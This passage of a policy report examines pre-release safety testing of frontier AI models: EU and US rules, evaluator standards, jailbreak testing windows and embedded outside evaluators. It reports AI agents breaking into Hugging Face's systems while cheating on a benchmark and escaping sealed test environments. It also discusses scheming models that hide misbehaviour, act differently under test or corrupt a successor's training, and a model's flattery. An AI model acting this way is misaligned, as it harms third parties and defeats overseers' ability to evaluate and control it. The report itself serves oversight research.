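| AI Evaluator Forum's letter (September 2026) | No figure | Any relevant system | Equal to that of senior staff who do similar assessments | AI risks, incidents and company practices |
| White House accord (September 2026) | No figure announced | Not specified | Left open | Left open |

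### The EU's 20 business days

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them. Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, evaluators must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The appendix gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is weaker than a fixed minimum, because a developer could argue that a particular test needed less time.

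The time provision applies to safeguard tests as well as capability evaluations, because Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test their safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaking. Evaluators must also get enough computing power to repeat their runs, and engineering help to find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. But Appendix 3.4 doesn't require anyone to test the final configuration. It singles out only the version with the fewest safeguards, which is useful mainly for measuring capability.

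Developers must bring in outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies when a developer has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find anyone qualified. The second applies when a model is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or safer. For the second, the developer compares the two models' scores on quick capability benchmarks and checks for known differences that could make the new one materially more dangerous. A model that is no more capable but easier to jailbreak could therefore go without outside testing if nobody has noticed the weakness.

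Actual testing periods have mostly been shorter than 20 business days. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with an AI model's help, and spot-checked them. The longest recent window in the collection is METR's with GPT-5, which began four weeks before release, although METR's work took three weeks. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo gave no formal assessment of that model, because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop.

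If a team of four attacked a product for 20 business days and found nothing, the rule of three implies that the public would likely find at most about 47 jailbreaks in 10,000 hours. If the team found nothing in one week, the maximum would be 188. The longer test is a real improvement, but it still leaves room for many public jailbreaks.

Among the cases already described, the extra time would have helped most with Claude Fable 5, because UK AISI had only a brief period to work towards a universal jailbreak. The Code would have done little about the recipes for petrol bombs that GPT-5 gave out on its first day. It names four risks that developers must always assess:

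- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other risks and do some open-ended testing, but only for dangers large enough to affect society as a whole.

The Code probably wouldn't have stopped the release of GPT-5.6, even though UK AISI expected more universal jailbreaks. A developer that finds a risk unacceptable must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. But the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk, so OpenAI could have judged the remaining jailbreaks acceptable.

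After release, the Code requires developers to give suitable outside evaluators free access to the most capable public version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow their disclosure rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. This would make disputes like the one over Pliny the Liberator's screenshots easier to settle. An evaluator could repeat the attack, compare the answer with one from the version with the fewest safeguards, and publish the result, though only after the product had been released with the weakness.

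### American rules

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a framework under which the federal government can spend up to a month vetting the most advanced models for national security risks before release. Developers can choose whether to take part (Newsday, 2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month contains about as many working days as the EU's figure, but it is the most the government can expect under the order, and companies can offer less.

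The framework that supports the order is confidential. In September, a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The government has a reason to keep its test questions secret, because attackers could learn from them what it looks for and developers could learn what to train on. That reason doesn't apply to how long testing lasts, which model version is tested or whether the safeguards are on. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a favourable government review is any evidence that a model resists jailbreaks.

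The Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5 involved software vulnerabilities, so it falls within the order's subject matter. Fable 5 came out a week after Trump signed the order, too soon for a full month of vetting under it. But government bodies had already spent time attacking the safeguards, apparently without finding that bypass, so it isn't clear that a formal framework would have changed the outcome.

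State law has so far dealt more with disclosure than with testing conditions. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. It doesn't set a minimum testing period or specify which version evaluators must receive, so a report could disclose that outsiders took part without stating how long they had to test.

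### What evaluators ask of themselves

AEF-1 places duties on evaluators and makes requests of developers. SecureBio, which helped write it, has published how it applies the standard to its own work. SecureBio asks developers for a model snapshot as close as possible to the public release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards, and for another without safety filters or safety training. In its public reports, it states which configurations it had and for how long, and says if the access was too poor to support a conclusion. Developers see each report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't have a result removed because it makes them look bad.

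An evaluator can't force a company to grant these testing conditions. The standard mainly changes what readers find out. It would have cleared up some of the confusion over which checkpoint of o1 OpenAI had tested, but it wouldn't have helped testers find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.

Another of SecureBio's practices could help red-teamers detect incomplete repairs. SecureBio keeps some of its test questions private and regularly compares models' scores on the private and shared sets. A large gap suggests that the shared questions have leaked or that a developer has trained on them. Red-teamers could similarly report some versions of a jailbreak, hold back others, and try the held-back ones after the repair. If those still worked, the developer would know before release that its fix was too narrow. With GPT-5.6, this method could have shown how many of the known variations still worked after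 each repair. The drawback is that testers would withhold working attacks for a few days from the only people able to block them.

The companies prefer more discretion. In *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate". It says these assessments can confirm a company's claims, use independent methods or supply expertise that the company lacks. Those are good reasons to invite evaluators, but "where appropriate" leaves each company to decide when it needs them.

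### Apollo's case for starting earlier

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models also got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' real systems (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished product can't prevent accidents that happen before it is finished, and points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development.

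Apollo gives three reasons why tests of a final checkpoint are insufficient. First, some of the worst risks may come from internal use, long before release. For example, a model with hidden aims might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. It matters, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs. Third, models may behave better when they recognise a test.

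All three concern what a model might do by itself. They are less persuasive as criticisms of jailbreak testing, because the public can only attack the released product.

Apollo Research had already proposed earlier testing in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), which suggests that outsiders study the later stages of training as well as the finished model. Apollo reasons that a scheming model escapes detection at the end of training only if it is careful about when it misbehaves and its thinking is too obscure for evaluators to predict what it would do in other situations. Signs of scheming might appear partway through training and then disappear from view. Apollo considers this likely but says it is very uncertain.

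Evaluators could test intermediate checkpoints, either directly or by sending the developer a fixed set of tests to run. They could inspect the training data, the training tasks and the scores the model received on them. They could also review a log of the problems the developer noticed during training and how it responded.

The log is the most relevant of these to jailbreaks, although Apollo proposes it for a different reason. Apollo worries that a developer who keeps training away visible signs of trouble may end up with a model that only looks better. Developers can make the same mistake with safeguards if they train on reported jailbreak prompts without fixing the underlying fault. A record of each reported jailbreak and its repair would show which they had done.

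Trade secrets are the biggest obstacle. Apollo separates secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit into a sentence, such as a detail of the algorithm. A developer can protect the first kind by keeping the data on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. Evaluators will remember the second kind, so developers would have to rely on confidentiality agreements, as companies do with financial auditors. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, whose secrets are worth less.

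Delay is less of a problem, because an assessment of training can run during training, whereas a test of the final checkpoint holds up the release. The lack of a proper test is harder to overcome. Apollo concedes that even an evaluator with perfect access wouldn't yet know how to test properly for the emergence of scheming, since nobody has seen it happen outside experiments. Apollo also intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in companies agreeing to them.

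An inspection of training would have had a better chance of catching GPT-4o's flattery than any other failure that became public after release. An outsider looking at the update's new training signals might have asked what they rewarded, though the inspection would have had to cover more than scheming. Inspecting training wouldn't have revealed that a four-message conversation could get a bomb recipe out of GPT-5.

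### Assessing whole companies, and waiting before internal use

METR has argued since at least January 2025 for earlier tests and better security throughout development. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), it accepted that testing before release can prevent many harms, but warned that even before release, employees could misuse a model internally, the model could act against its developer's wishes, and someone could steal its weights.

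In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot in which it assessed companies instead of single models. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites METR's May 2026 report as an early use of AEF-1. Company assessments can cover matters that aren't specific to one model, such as whether a company's monitors have gaps and how staff react to a warning. METR later proposed a similar approach to investigating incidents. According to Tom's Guide, investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour.

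A company-level assessment could have caught the kind of fault behind the Hugging Face break-in if assessors had checked whether the test environments were sealed. It might also have caught the lack of a required sycophancy test, which allowed the release of the flattering GPT-4o. Such an assessment is a poor way to find jailbreaks. Assessors could learn that a company had spent nearly all its red-teaming hours on biology and recommend testing more areas, but someone would still have to attack the model to find the jailbreaks.

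A proposal from November 2026 would have developers wait a fixed period before using a new model internally. The argument for waiting at this stage is that a company can still use a model it withholds from the public. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a provisional post from July, warns against delaying public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. By then, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos from the general public for four months.

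Unlike a testing period that ends when the tests do, a fixed wait gives nobody a reason to hurry the evaluators, because finishing early doesn't shorten it. But the wait slows the company's own research, and a competitor that doesn't wait could get ahead.

The wait would mostly help capability evaluators and people studying how a model behaves by itself. Before internal use, a developer may not have built the classifiers and account controls that will protect the public version, so red-teamers would learn little about them. The wait also wouldn't necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time, and a company would run more tests during a waiting period.

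### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models.

Six days after the pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. They set out five minimum conditions:

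1. Evaluators must be independent, with no other significant commercial business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators must be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive material, and to speak directly to the company's board.
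4. Companies must not retaliate, in court or by cutting off funding, when the findings are unflattering.
5. Evaluators should have the same access to systems, data, offices and staff as the senior employees who do comparable work.

The signatories do not specify a minimum number of days for testing. The length of any one test matters less when a team works inside the company permanently, but that team could still receive the launch configuration only two days before release.

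On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large technology companies signed the White House accord. The voluntary accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). CNBC reported that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what access they would have or whom they would report to. A company could therefore comply with the accord without finding any of the weaknesses described so far.

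Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and it has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. The letter's signatories allow payment, but a joint business group breaks their condition about other commercial business. Anthropic is also discussing pilots that nonprofits would pay for themselves.

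By mid-October, METR had employee-level access at Anthropic too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist Jacob Krell welcomed the step but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. His criticism applies to any assessment that tries to cover a whole company, but six people could do much more if they focused on one well-chosen question.

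OpenAI moved more slowly. In early October, it had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and no public evidence settles the matter. Embedded evaluators depend on staff who will tell them where to look, but one of the two employees said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties.

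On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of partners and its decision to act without being forced to, but judged that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to keep its commitments under the White House accord, which are much looser.

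Access of this kind isn't yet evidence of safety, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. Readers will need to know what the evaluators examined, which versions they saw and what they couldn't check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the findings have to influence the company's decisions, or the exercise "may not amount to much". Apollo also wants evaluators to test specific safety claims made by the developer. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four, including that training never rewarded a model for subverting its developers and that no model tried to do so during internal use. Developers could make similar claims about safeguards, such as that a repair blocks a whole family of attacks, and let evaluators try to disprove them.

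Embedded evaluators would have had a good chance of catching GPT-4o's flattery, because they could have taken the expert testers' doubts directly to the board. They could also have noticed that GPT-5's testers had concentrated on biology. OpenAI already knew that more universal jailbreaks were likely in GPT-5.6, so evaluators could have changed the outcome only by persuading the company to delay the release.

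The promised or required testing conditions would add little to the search for new kinds of attack. Six people attacking the model full-time would contribute 240 hours a week, and the public could match that within a couple of hours of a popular model's release.
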